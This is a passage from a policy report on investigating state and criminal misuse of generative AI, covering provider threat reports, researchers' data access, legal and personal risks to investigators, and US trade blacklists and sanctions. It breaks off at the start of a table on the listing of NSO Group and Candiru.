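| Operation | What Anthropic found | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Uyghurs in Syria | The operator profiled people and tried to recruit informants with offers of payment | Whether the operator was a contractor or a Chinese state security body |
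| Profiling of social media users in Iran and the Gulf | A commercial platform in its pilot stage, and more than 255 fake accounts in preparation | Whether anyone had used the vendor's more intrusive services on real targets |
| Two Iranian surveillance units | 16 accounts, and tools that fed one central case-management system | Whether one unit had really profiled 6,388 people in a year, as it claimed |
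| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Instructions that named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work | Whether the files and ghost-written UN testimony reached the people they were meant for |
| Political posts in Kenya | Requests for batches of exactly 50 posts that would look spontaneous | Who was behind the operation |

Prompts can show in great detail what someone is working on without showing who employs them. In the Syrian case, Anthropic had only low confidence that the operator was a contractor. It was more confident that the operation was aligned with the Chinese government, because the operator wrote in Chinese, pursued targets that matched Chinese state security priorities and drafted bids for government surveillance contracts.

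Anthropic was highly confident that UAE officials were behind the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood. In the PRISONBREAK case, Citizen Lab had to rely on posting times and other public clues, whereas Anthropic could read the operator's own statement of the mission. This statement is not conclusive, because a contractor hoping for work might also name important officials as its intended readers. But Anthropic also found that the operator had paid for the network of accounts that spread the content.

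Sometimes outside evidence supports a provider's findings. Anthropic linked the platform for profiling people in Iran and the Gulf to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company. In 2023, Forbidden Stories had described an S2T sales brochure from leaked Colombian military files, and the capabilities it listed closely matched what Anthropic saw. Together the findings are stronger than either alone, because Anthropic had evidence of somebody building the product that the brochure advertised. Anthropic says its findings independently corroborate the journalists' investigation, although it relied on public research to establish what kind of company S2T is.

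The September report contains indicators for several operations, including account names, websites and malicious programs. Critics had faulted Anthropic's November 2025 report for lacking such indicators.

### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI's February 2026 report contains seven case studies on scams, covert influence operations and apparent attempts to deceive American officials. It is narrower than Anthropic's September report but explains more fully how investigators compared prompts with public evidence.

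For example, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement described using a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone to spread false claims that the dissident Jie Lijian had died. Voice of America had reported in October 2023 that such material spread that August. OpenAI then found an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that had posted an obituary on 24 August. OpenAI said the post closely resembled the user's description but did not directly tie the account to a particular operation. An independent investigator could have found the obituary, but would probably not have known about the status report that described the campaign.

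OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts. One produced posts blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI thought its users probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments, but did not name the company or its clients. The other group criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Its prompts used terms associated with China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish the users' exact affiliation.

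OpenAI had a direct interest in this subject because it needs data centres and because some X accounts in the report claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their data. OpenAI called those claims entirely false. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company linked them to the second group through reposts and other behaviour on X. Another lab could check this kind of evidence, but the report gives screenshots rather than a list of the accounts.

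Anthropic and OpenAI both say when they cannot verify an operator's claims. Both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far the content has spread, so their ratings are easier to compare. They also exchange information that the public doesn't see. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation because OpenAI had told it about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service.

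### Why providers keep the records private

Privacy is the most serious reason providers withhold records from outside investigators. A provider's records contain information about many people besides its customers. Anthropic alleged that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had passed live conversations with their own customers through Claude, some of which included sensitive information. Publishing those conversations would help outsiders test the allegation but would also expose the companies' customers, who may never have heard of Anthropic.

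The law also limits disclosure. In the European Union, a company needs a legal basis to give personal data to a researcher. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts when some online services can reveal what their users write. Congress passed it in 1986 with email and stored files in mind, so its application to chatbots is debatable.

Providers also have security reasons to withhold details. Anthropic says it built detection tools around the habits of several of the operators it banned, and those operators could learn what to change from a full description of those habits.

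Protecting their reputation is a less respectable reason for companies to withhold information. Every case in a threat report is evidence that a company's product helped someone do harm, and the company decides which cases to include. Anthropic admitted that its safeguards had not performed uniformly in three linked Chinese surveillance cases. That admission is more credible than praise for its own safeguards would be, but readers can't tell what Anthropic left out.

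Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that companies must not use concerns about intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information that could help governments. Sharing such information with governments would not necessarily help independent investigators. Anthropic already shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners when it considers this appropriate, but neither has to pass it on to a university lab.

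### The Citizen Lab proposals

The people whom operators spy on may never have used the provider's services, so the company may have no account through which to warn them. In October 2026, three Citizen Lab researchers took up this problem in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026), which calls on AI companies to help curb the misuse of their technology against people abroad. Transnational repression means governments' efforts to intimidate and silence critics living in other countries.

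*Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a summary by the website anoni.net, describes the detail in Anthropic's September report as welcome, because earlier warnings had mostly extrapolated from what AI could do. But it points out that the report covered only what one company could detect over a short period, and that some of the report's attributions were uncertain. The report also did not show that any of the surveillance had led to a physical attack.

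They want companies to treat transnational repression as a separate category of threat in their disclosures. They think OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may face similar operations, but nobody can compare the companies without standardised reporting. They also want providers to warn affected communities in languages and formats they can understand. Google and Apple already warn their own users about state-backed attacks, but an AI provider would often have to reach people through community groups.

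A warning to a whole community is harder to act on than a notice to one person. Someone who hears that a government is watching Uyghur exiles doesn't know whether to change their phone or move house. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Is Powering Transnational Repression* notes that fear of surveillance also leads people to censor themselves, so a vague warning could help the operator silence them. Providers could reduce this risk by giving trusted groups the names and accounts in an operator's files, so that those groups can contact the people concerned.

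Pundyk and colleagues suggest detecting misuse by looking for combinations of activities rather than obvious keywords. A user who monitors social media, works out where people are, infers their politics and lists their weaknesses may be running a surveillance operation. This approach should catch more than a search for words like "dissident", but it could also catch independent investigators. When Citizen Lab studied PRISONBREAK, it monitored accounts, estimated their operators' time zone and considered their political motives. A provider would need a way to distinguish investigators from surveillance operators before banning anyone, which is one reason researchers want safe harbours (promises or laws that protect good-faith work).

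They want companies to preserve detailed records of incidents, including data that could identify the operator. *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), the Chinese version of the summary, explains that some cases of digital repression have ended in physical harm and led to lawsuits or criminal investigations. Current retention rules may not be enough. Anthropic's 30-day retention requirement for business customers covers only its most capable models, and the operators in its September report used other models, except in one distillation case.

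The privacy objection is particularly strong here because the evidence may itself endanger people. Operators in the Chinese cases collected birth dates, immigration dates and details of relatives still living in Xinjiang. A provider that kept those files for years would hold a copy of the surveillance data, which a hacker could steal or a government could demand. Pundyk and colleagues accept that local laws determine what companies should preserve and that the question is disputed. A provider could keep the full content only in confirmed cases, store it separately and require a court order to open it, while deleting ordinary conversations on the usual schedule.

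Anoni.net found no public response to the proposals from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind or xAI by 8 November 2026.

### Access to social media data

When providers' records are closed, investigators depend more on the platforms where operators publish, but those have become harder to study too. Twitter, now X, ended free research access to its API in 2023. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a free tool that showed journalists and researchers which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to approved academic and nonprofit researchers but excludes most commercial newsrooms.

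Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to data from platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at nonprofits, can ask these services directly for data that is already public.

Researchers who want non-public data must request it through a national regulator. Rules that took effect on 29 October 2025 set out the procedure. The regulator checks that the applicants belong to a research organisation, disclose their funding and can protect the data, and then asks the platform to provide it. The platform can ask for the request to be changed if it does not have the data, or if providing it would create serious security risks or reveal trade secrets.

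A university team could use this procedure to study the smear campaign before France's municipal elections, since threats to elections are among the risks the law covers. It might, for example, ask whether the fake accounts shared a registration address. Citizen Lab would find it harder to justify a request about PRISONBREAK, because the research must concern risks within the EU and the accounts mainly addressed people in Iran. Security companies and most journalists can't apply for non-public data unless they work with a research organisation. The procedure also takes time, and an operator can delete a network within hours.

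Researchers' right to data is only useful if platforms respect it. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data, and for problems with its paid blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements. The fine shows that the Commission will enforce Article 40, but it came more than two years after the duty began to apply to X.

This law has no category for chatbots. Grok's public replies are posts on X, so Article 40 covers them. It would cover a stand-alone chatbot, such as Grok's separate app, only if the Commission designated it, most plausibly as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation, but designating that feature would not automatically cover everything people do with ChatGPT. A regulator would also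 have good reason to give researchers totals or anonymised samples rather than private prompts, and such data would rarely identify an operator.

### Models that run out of sight

A provider can disclose only what passes through its own service. Anthropic found that a consultant, probably based in Mali's capital, had used Claude to design and program a surveillance system called Lakana 360 for the country's state intelligence service. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and can produce a file on any phone number. The finished system runs on the agency's own computers with a local model, so it was not shut down when Anthropic banned the consultant's account. After the ban, Anthropic could no longer observe the project.

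Threat reports are therefore most informative about operators who choose commercial services and stay on them. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said some had moved to open-weight models when the company's safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble (Sabin (2026), in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*). If a future report describes fewer cases, readers won't know whether misuse has fallen or moved elsewhere. OpenAI's earlier evidence suggested that Chinese operators favoured Chinese models, and in June it could not say why these two groups had used ChatGPT instead.

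Scans of the internet give outsiders a partial view of open-weight models. In a 293-day study, SentinelOne and Censys found about 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for using such models, in 130 countries. The researchers could read the stored instructions for roughly a quarter of the models they observed and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity.

The researchers had evidence of possible harm for just under 2% of models (a quarter of 7.5%). The true share would be that low if none of the unreadable instructions were harmful, and about 77% if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the scan can't narrow the range without assuming that the readable servers resemble the others.

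The owner of an exposed server may not be its operator, because strangers can send requests to it. Scans are also unlikely to find careful operators. If an intelligence agency keeps a system on an internal network, as Mali's may do, the system sends nothing to the public internet for a researcher to find. Investigators would probably need a leak, a seized computer or an insider to learn what such a system does.

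### Whether outside auditors will see misuse data

Auditors could check some of the claims in threat reports that readers otherwise have to take on trust. On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported a White House announcement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may be hired before they know what they have to check.

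Hiring an auditor does not determine which records the auditor can see. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* compares several American proposals for overseeing AI companies, including one for a network of vetted auditors under a government centre. All the proposals involve testing models for risks related to cybersecurity, biological weapons and escape from human control. An auditor can run these tests without reading any customer conversations.

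An audit of internal controls could go further by having an auditor draw a random sample of banned accounts, read the prompts in a secure room and judge whether they supported the company's conclusions. Sampling accounts that the company had investigated but not banned would also show whether it was overlooking important cases. The auditor could then publish the error rates without naming any users, which would avoid much of the privacy problem. Companies would have to agree to the audit, or regulators would have to require it.

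Even a thorough auditor would probably owe the company confidentiality, so a lab investigating a particular fraud could not expect the auditor to name the operator. An audit also would not cover models that run outside the company's systems. Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have all released open-weight models, and when people run those on their own machines, the companies have no prompts to show an auditor.

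## Legal and personal risks to investigators

Unlike auditors, independent investigators usually work without the company's permission, and their methods can bring them into conflict with AI providers, social networks, governments and the operators themselves. The legal risk depends mostly on what the investigator does. Many of the important cases are American because most of the large AI providers and social networks are American.

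### Testing a service against its terms

An investigator might use a false name to question Clara, the fake letting agency's chatbot, or ask a commercial model for something its terms forbid, to see whether it complies. Either act could break a contract. Researchers used to worry more about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-crime law, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Some prosecutors and courts thought that breaking the computer owner's rules counted as exceeding authorised access.

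The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. This broke his department's rules, but he was entitled to use the database, so the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Under this ruling, someone who is allowed into part of a computer doesn't commit this crime by entering it for a bad reason. The Court did not decide whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, limit authorised access, or whether written rules can limit it too.

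An investigator who asks questions the provider forbids from an ordinary account faces little risk under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Returning after a ban is riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had broken the law by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it in writing to stop. Trying an access key found in a scammer's program would be riskier still, because the key gives access to someone else's account.

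Providers rarely need to sue, since they can close an investigator's account. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the film artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether the generator would reproduce scenes from films. He opened new accounts to continue, and the company banned those too.

### Collecting data automatically

Investigators who need thousands of posts often scrape them, using a program to copy web pages in bulk. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court applied *Van Buren* and held that scraping pages open to everyone probably doesn't break the computer-crime law. But a lower court found that hiQ, a data company, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

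It is less clear whether the same reasoning protects someone who copies files that a company exposed by mistake, as Discover-Tech did. In 2012, a jury convicted Andrew Auernheimer for his part in collecting iPad users' email addresses from an AT&T server that required no password. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014, but only because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state.

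The best-known lawsuit over scraping for research is *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. X sued CCDH in July 2023, long before the nonprofit's study of Grok. It made two main accusations:

- CCDH had broken X's terms by scraping posts for a report on ten accounts that X had reinstated.
- CCDH had used a login belonging to another nonprofit, the European Climate Foundation, to get X's data from Brandwatch, a company that analyses social media. X argued that this broke the computer-crime law and interfered with its contract with Brandwatch.

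X sought tens of millions of dollars, mainly for advertising revenue it said it had lost because of CCDH's reports. It did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's case against CCDH in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He held that X could not use a contract claim to recover money it had lost because people read CCDH's reports. The computer-crime claim failed because X had not shown that CCDH's access had damaged its systems or data. The Knight First Amendment Institute had joined other groups in arguing that companies should not be able to use contract claims to punish criticism.

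X appealed. At the hearing, one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*.

The dismissal is of limited help to researchers, because Breyer did not hold that they may ignore a ban on scraping. A company that could show scraping had overloaded its servers might do better than X did. X has also changed its terms, which since November 2024 have required anyone who collects more than a million posts in a day to pay $15,000 per million. At that rate, collecting all 4.6 million Grok images in CCDH's estimate in one day would cost $69,000. Bouchaud's 20,000 images were far below the limit. It is uncertain whether a court would enforce this term against a researcher.

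### Taking software apart

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software. C4ADS probably did not do this when it unpacked CloudSeven and KT Smart Translation, because Electron's archive format is public and does not restrict access. Breaking SCRM Champion's encryption might have counted as bypassing such a measure.

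Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research, meaning work to find or fix a security flaw. An investigator who wants to know which AI model a scam program uses isn't looking for a flaw in the program, so the exemption may not apply.

In 2024, supporters of AI research asked for a new exemption from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that would let people bypass protections on AI models to study bias and other harmful outputs. The Librarian of Congress refused in October, on the Copyright Office's advice. The office thought researchers' main obstacles were companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption could not remove. This suggests that just typing an awkward request into a chatbot doesn't usually violate section 1201, but researchers have no exemption to rely on if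 a court disagrees.

Software licences often also forbid reverse engineering. The makers of a scam tool would have to identify themselves to sue an investigator over this, which KT's developers seem unlikely to do. A legitimate company whose program scammers have adopted would be more likely to sue.

### Handling illegal images

US law on child sexual abuse images makes no exception for research. It covers AI-made images that are indistinguishable from photographs of real children, and simply possessing one can lead to years in prison. A narrow defence protects someone who has fewer than three images, promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, and lets no one but the police see them, so an investigator can't ask a second lab to check the finding.

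This makes scraping a service like Grok dangerous even when the researcher does not want such images. Bouchaud and CCDH both reviewed Grok images that seemed to show children. Some of those images may have been legal, since a picture of a child in swimwear isn't necessarily an abuse image, but nobody could be sure of that before looking at them.

An investigator who asks a model to make an illegal image could be guilty of producing it. The Tech Transparency Project avoided this risk by testing nudify apps with pictures of fictional women.

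In a 2023 study of LAION-5B, a large collection of links to images for training AI, the Stanford Internet Observatory avoided viewing suspected abuse images by comparing the collection with digital fingerprints of known ones. A Canadian child-protection charity confirmed many of the matches. This method works poorly for detecting AI misuse because a newly generated image has no fingerprint on any list.

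### Naming a company

Accusing the wrong company or person can lead to a defamation claim. C4ADS avoided this risk by recognising that the copyright details in KT's program were defaults.

The risk of losing a defamation suit varies by country. In the United States, a company that counts as a public figure has to prove that the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth. In England, the publisher usually has to prove that the claim was true or rely on another defence, such as the public interest.

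Companies with offices in several countries may be able to choose where to sue. X brought a defamation case in Ireland against Media Matters, an American watchdog that had reported on advertisements beside extremist posts. A California judge ordered X to stop pursuing it. *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* (Varona, 2025) reports that an appeals court lifted the order because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for the case to move to California. A 2010 US law prevents American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of US free-speech standards, but it does not protect assets abroad.

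In January 2016, the Canadian internet-filtering company Netsweeper sued the University of Toronto and Ron Deibert over a Citizen Lab report about censorship in Yemen. It sought more than three million Canadian dollars but dropped the case three months later. The university could pay for a defence, but a freelance investigator might have had to withdraw the report.

### Demands for investigators' files

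A company can also try to get an investigator's files through a lawsuit in which the investigator is not a party. When WhatsApp sued NSO Group over attacks on about 1,400 users, NSO wanted documents and testimony from Citizen Lab, which had helped identify some of the victims. Because the lab is in Canada, NSO asked the California court for a letter rogatory, a formal request for a foreign court's help.

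NSO argued that the lab had information about whether anyone had installed Pegasus on the phones, and about why the lab and WhatsApp had classed some of the targets as members of "civil society", such as journalists and lawyers. In *WhatsApp Inc. et al v. NSO Group Technologies Limited et al*, Judge Hamilton (2024) rejected the first argument in March because NSO could get the technical information from WhatsApp. She put off deciding on the second but doubted that it was relevant.

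NSO tried again and lost in May. Mealey's *Judge Denies Letter Rogatory To Name ‘Civil Society’ Members Targeted By Spyware* (2024) explains that NSO hoped to show its customers had targeted terrorists and criminals. Hamilton decided that NSO could make this argument without the lab's files. According to The Record, she also refused to let NSO question a Citizen Lab researcher or obtain the messages the lab and WhatsApp exchanged before the lawsuit.

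But The Intercept (2024) reports that NSO had already received thousands of documents about Citizen Lab's investigation from WhatsApp and Meta. An investigator who shares evidence with a company therefore has to consider who might later sue that company. C4ADS and AP would face the same problem if one of the tool makers sued OpenAI over its bans.

In 2025, OpenAI demanded documents from at least seven nonprofits while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. These groups had mostly criticised OpenAI's plans to change its corporate structure rather than investigated misuse. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for his private messages with Californian legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said the dispute had made it harder to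 get insurance.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know who funded Encode and whether Musk was involved, because Encode had supported Musk's case in court. That was a reasonable question about a group that had taken part in the lawsuit, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed a campaigner's messages about state legislation. Encode and the Midas Project both denied that Musk funded them.

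Some US courts protect researchers' sources. In 1998, a federal appeals court refused to make two business professors give Microsoft their confidential interviews with employees of its rival Netscape. But this protection isn't absolute, and researchers may have to pay lawyers to claim it. A former scam worker deciding whether to talk to an investigator can't be sure that a court would let the investigator keep the interview confidential.

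Politicians can also demand investigators' files. A committee of the US House of Representatives subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory on the theory that its disinformation research was censorship. *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Marco Rubio, et al* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) recounts that the observatory lost its funding and leaders under pressure from this inquiry and private lawsuits, and eventually wound down.

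### Visa bans

That opinion came from an immigration case. In May 2025, the US State Department announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who censored Americans. In December, it told consular staff to look for visa applicants who had worked on disinformation, fact-checking, content moderation, or trust and safety, the industry's term for preventing abuse of online services. Many AI company employees who receive outsiders' reports of misuse have done such work.

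On 23 December, Secretary of State Marco Rubio barred five people from the United States. He accused them of leading "organized efforts to coerce American platforms to censor, demonetize, and suppress American viewpoints". They were Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which rated news sites; Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German nonprofit that helps victims of online abuse; and Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner.

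Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) had the most to lose because he lives in Washington as a permanent resident. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025) reports that on Christmas Day a judge barred officials from detaining him. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had declared him deportable four days earlier. CCDH's study of Grok can't have been the reason for Rubio's decision, because it wasn't published until January.

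The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, challenged the whole policy in March 2026. It said that some members had narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public, and it had suspended its own events in the United States. The government replied that the policy targeted only people who helped foreign governments censor Americans.

Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy on 14 July. He accepted that the government has a legitimate interest in stopping foreign officials from suppressing Americans' speech. But the government had not connected any of the four nonprofit leaders to a foreign government's use of power, and its lawyer could not when asked. Its stated grounds included a report on hate speech and a petition for researchers' access to platform data. Boasberg concluded that the policy probably violated the First Amendment because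 it threatened people who wanted more moderation but not those who wanted less.

The law firm Fragomen says the suspension protects all visa applicants and holders who work in the affected fields, not only the coalition's members. But it is temporary, and officials can still examine the social media posts of most applicants for temporary visas. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* lists a 4 November order in which the court clarified the suspension at the coalition's request.

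Judge Loretta Preska, however, dismissed Ahmed's own case on 8 September (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). She said that Ahmed "very well may have valid causes of action" but that a recent appeal ruling left her without jurisdiction to hear them.

She may have meant the case of Mohsen Mahdawi, a pro-Palestinian activist. Sundaram's *Appeals court overturns ruling releasing ex-Columbia student activist from ICE detention* (2026) reports that the appeals court for New York sent his challenge to immigration court in July. Preska kept the ban on detaining Ahmed in place for five business days so that he could appeal. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *We will not be silenced* (2026) says the group asked her to extend it.

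The two rulings are compatible because Boasberg reviewed the policy and expressly declined to review any individual decision. A researcher the government has already singled out may therefore have less protection than one who only fears being singled out.

### Retaliation by the people under investigation

Operators and their allies can also target investigators without taking legal action. In December 2018, a man who claimed to work for a technology company in Madrid invited the Citizen Lab researcher Bahr Abdul Razzak to a hotel in Toronto. He soon brought up the lab's work on NSO Group and asked whether Abdul Razzak hated Israel. The lab found that the Madrid company did not exist.

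In January 2019, another man, supposedly from a Paris consultancy, asked Abdul Razzak's colleague John Scott-Railton to lunch in New York. Scott-Railton recorded the conversation and arranged for AP journalists to interrupt it. Journalists later identified the man as a former Israeli security official. NSO denied any involvement, and nobody has publicly proved who sent the two men.

Investigators can face physical danger too. Kolobrodova cites the case of Christo Grozev, formerly of the investigative group Bellingcat, whom a Bulgarian spy ring targeted in retaliation for his research on Russia.

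Before C4ADS downloaded the scam tools, it considered how the gangs and software makers might respond. It expected the danger to come from the websites and programs they controlled, and identified four risks:

- **Device fingerprinting:** A website can see a visitor's operating system, fonts, screen size and time zone. Together these may identify one researcher's computer.
- **Network exposure:** An office usually has a fixed internet address, which could tell a gang that a nonprofit was investigating it and help the gang attack the office's network.
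- **Hostile content:** A scam tool or website might install malicious code on a computer that has access to the researcher's accounts and shared files.
- **Cross-contamination:** A researcher's ordinary browsing and the investigation can leak into each other.

Fingerprinting can also hide evidence. Kolobrodova recalls that Uber once showed suspected regulators a fake version of its app. A scam site could likewise show investigators a harmless page while defrauding everyone else, so it helps to check the site from a second computer on another network. Even news sites can be dangerous. In 2021, researchers reported that attackers had put code linked to Candiru's spyware on Middle East Eye's website to infect selected readers.

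### What protects investigators

Most of the available protections were designed for people who look for security flaws or publish criticism.

| Protection | What it offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department policy of 2022 | Tells federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the computer-crime law | Civil lawsuits, state prosecutors, and research that isn't about security flaws |
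| Laws against abusive lawsuits | Let a judge dismiss some claims over public-interest speech early | Many places have no such law, and the defendant still has to go to court |
| Safe harbours from AI companies | Promise not to sue people who test the company's own systems within its rules | Lawsuits by anyone else, criminal charges and, often, account bans |
| UK plan for authorised testing | Would let approved organisations test whether models can make child abuse images | Anyone without approval, and investigations of operators |

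The Justice Department's policy is useful because a criminal charge is the most frightening possibility. But the policy only instructs prosecutors and gives investigators no rights, and a later administration could withdraw it. It also defines security research much as the section 1201 exemption does, so it may not cover someone trying to identify a scammer's model.

Breyer used California's law against abusive lawsuits to strike out X's state-law claims against CCDH. The law also generally requires the losing company to pay the defendant's legal fees for those claims. It does not apply to federal claims, such as those under the computer-crime act, and there is no equivalent federal law. The European Union adopted a similar directive in 2024, but it covers only cases with a cross-border element.

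Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed broader protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow the rules for disclosing problems. They also asked for a "technical" safe harbour against account bans, because a researcher who loses access can't continue even if nobody sues. To avoid choosing their own critics, companies could let universities or other trusted bodies decide who qualifies.

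*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a centre that would pass reports to every affected company. The centre could help when several models share a weakness.

One objection is that criminals would pose as researchers. Requiring investigators to register in advance or to report their findings would reduce that risk. But registration favours established labs, and if investigators must tell a company about a study beforehand, the company has time to prepare.

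Even the best of these promises would protect an investigator who tests whether Claude or ChatGPT can help a fraudster, but not one who takes apart the fraudster's own program. OpenAI can't promise that X won't sue over scraping or that a software maker won't sue for defamation.

In November 2025, the UK government announced a plan under which ministers would approve AI developers and child-protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test under safeguards whether models can produce child sexual abuse material. Producing this material is a crime even if the company that owns the model permits the test. An American university lab would still have to avoid such tests or leave them to the authorities.

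Freelancers and small nonprofits remain badly exposed, because they may have no lawyer or insurance and can lose a case by running out of money. Foreign researchers in the United States can lose their right to live there over work that would be lawful for an American colleague. The people who take the greatest risks may have no protection. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil smuggled records out of a guarded compound in Myanmar, and a legal safe harbour would not have helped him if the gang had caught him.

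## From findings to trade blacklists and sanctions

Citizen Lab and C4ADS can't punish anyone, but a government that accepts their findings can cut a company off from American technology, freeze its money or bar its executives from the country, all without a trial. The United States has used each of these measures against the spyware industry. It is not known to have used any of them in response to outside investigators catching a company misusing generative AI.

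### How the Entity List works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, publishes the Entity List. The list covered more than 3,400 entities in September 2025, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risk. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which entities to list. According to BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021), the committee adds an entity by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, so any participating department can block a removal.

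The committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It relied on the second ground in November 2026, when it added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and six others to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule cited a risk that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, but did not state that any diversion had happened.

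The committee doesn't have to warn the company, hold a hearing or publish its evidence. The reason it gives is often only a sentence or two, so investigators may never learn whether their work contributed to the decision.

Suppliers need a licence to send NSO Group or Candiru anything covered by US export rules, including some foreign-made products with American parts, and officials refuse applications by default. But a listing doesn't freeze a company's money, stop Americans from investing in it or make its products illegal.

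A listing also doesn't automatically cover the company's subsidiaries. A 2025 rule would have extended listings to businesses at least half owned by listed companies, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that rule suspended until 10 January 2027.

A listed company can ask the committee to remove it, as Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, did successfully in 2024. Citizen Lab had reported since 2018 that governments used Sandvine's equipment to block websites and deliver spyware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Additions to Entity List for Supporting Online Censorship and Surveillance* (2024) announced the listing in February 2024. The bureau reversed it that October, after Sandvine promised to stop doing business in dozens of undemocratic countries.

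An administration can also override the committee for political reasons. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the committee had approved listing the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 others in 2025. The Trump administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

### Treasury sanctions and visa restrictions

| Measure | Who decides | What it stops | What it leaves alone |
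|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee of several departments | Most supplies of US goods, software and technology | The company's money, investors and customers |
| Blocking sanctions | Usually the Treasury, in consultation with other departments | Nearly all dealings with Americans, and use of property in the United States | Business that never involves Americans or the US financial system |
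| Visa restrictions | The State Department | Travel to the United States | The company's business |

Blocking sanctions do more damage than an Entity List entry because most international companies need banks that deal in dollars. In October 2026, the United States imposed them on five Chinese entities connected with Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI secrets. The Office of Foreign Assets Control's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) froze their property and banned every transaction with them except importing goods. The case did not involve misuse of a model or outside researchers. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) attributes the evidence to Justice Department and FBI investigations.

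In February 2024, the State Department adopted a policy of refusing visas to people involved in misusing commercial spyware. Two months later it applied the policy to 13 people it did not name. The policy relies on a power to exclude foreigners whose presence could seriously harm US foreign policy. The government used the same power in 2025 against the nonprofit leaders it accused of censoring Americans.

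### Why the US listed NSO Group and Candiru

BIS announced on 3 November 2021 that it was listing NSO Group and Candiru. It said the companies had supplied spyware to governments that used it to target several groups of people and pursue critics abroad. Outsiders had published evidence on most of these points.

| The government's claim | What outsiders had published | What else officials may have known |
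|---|---|---|
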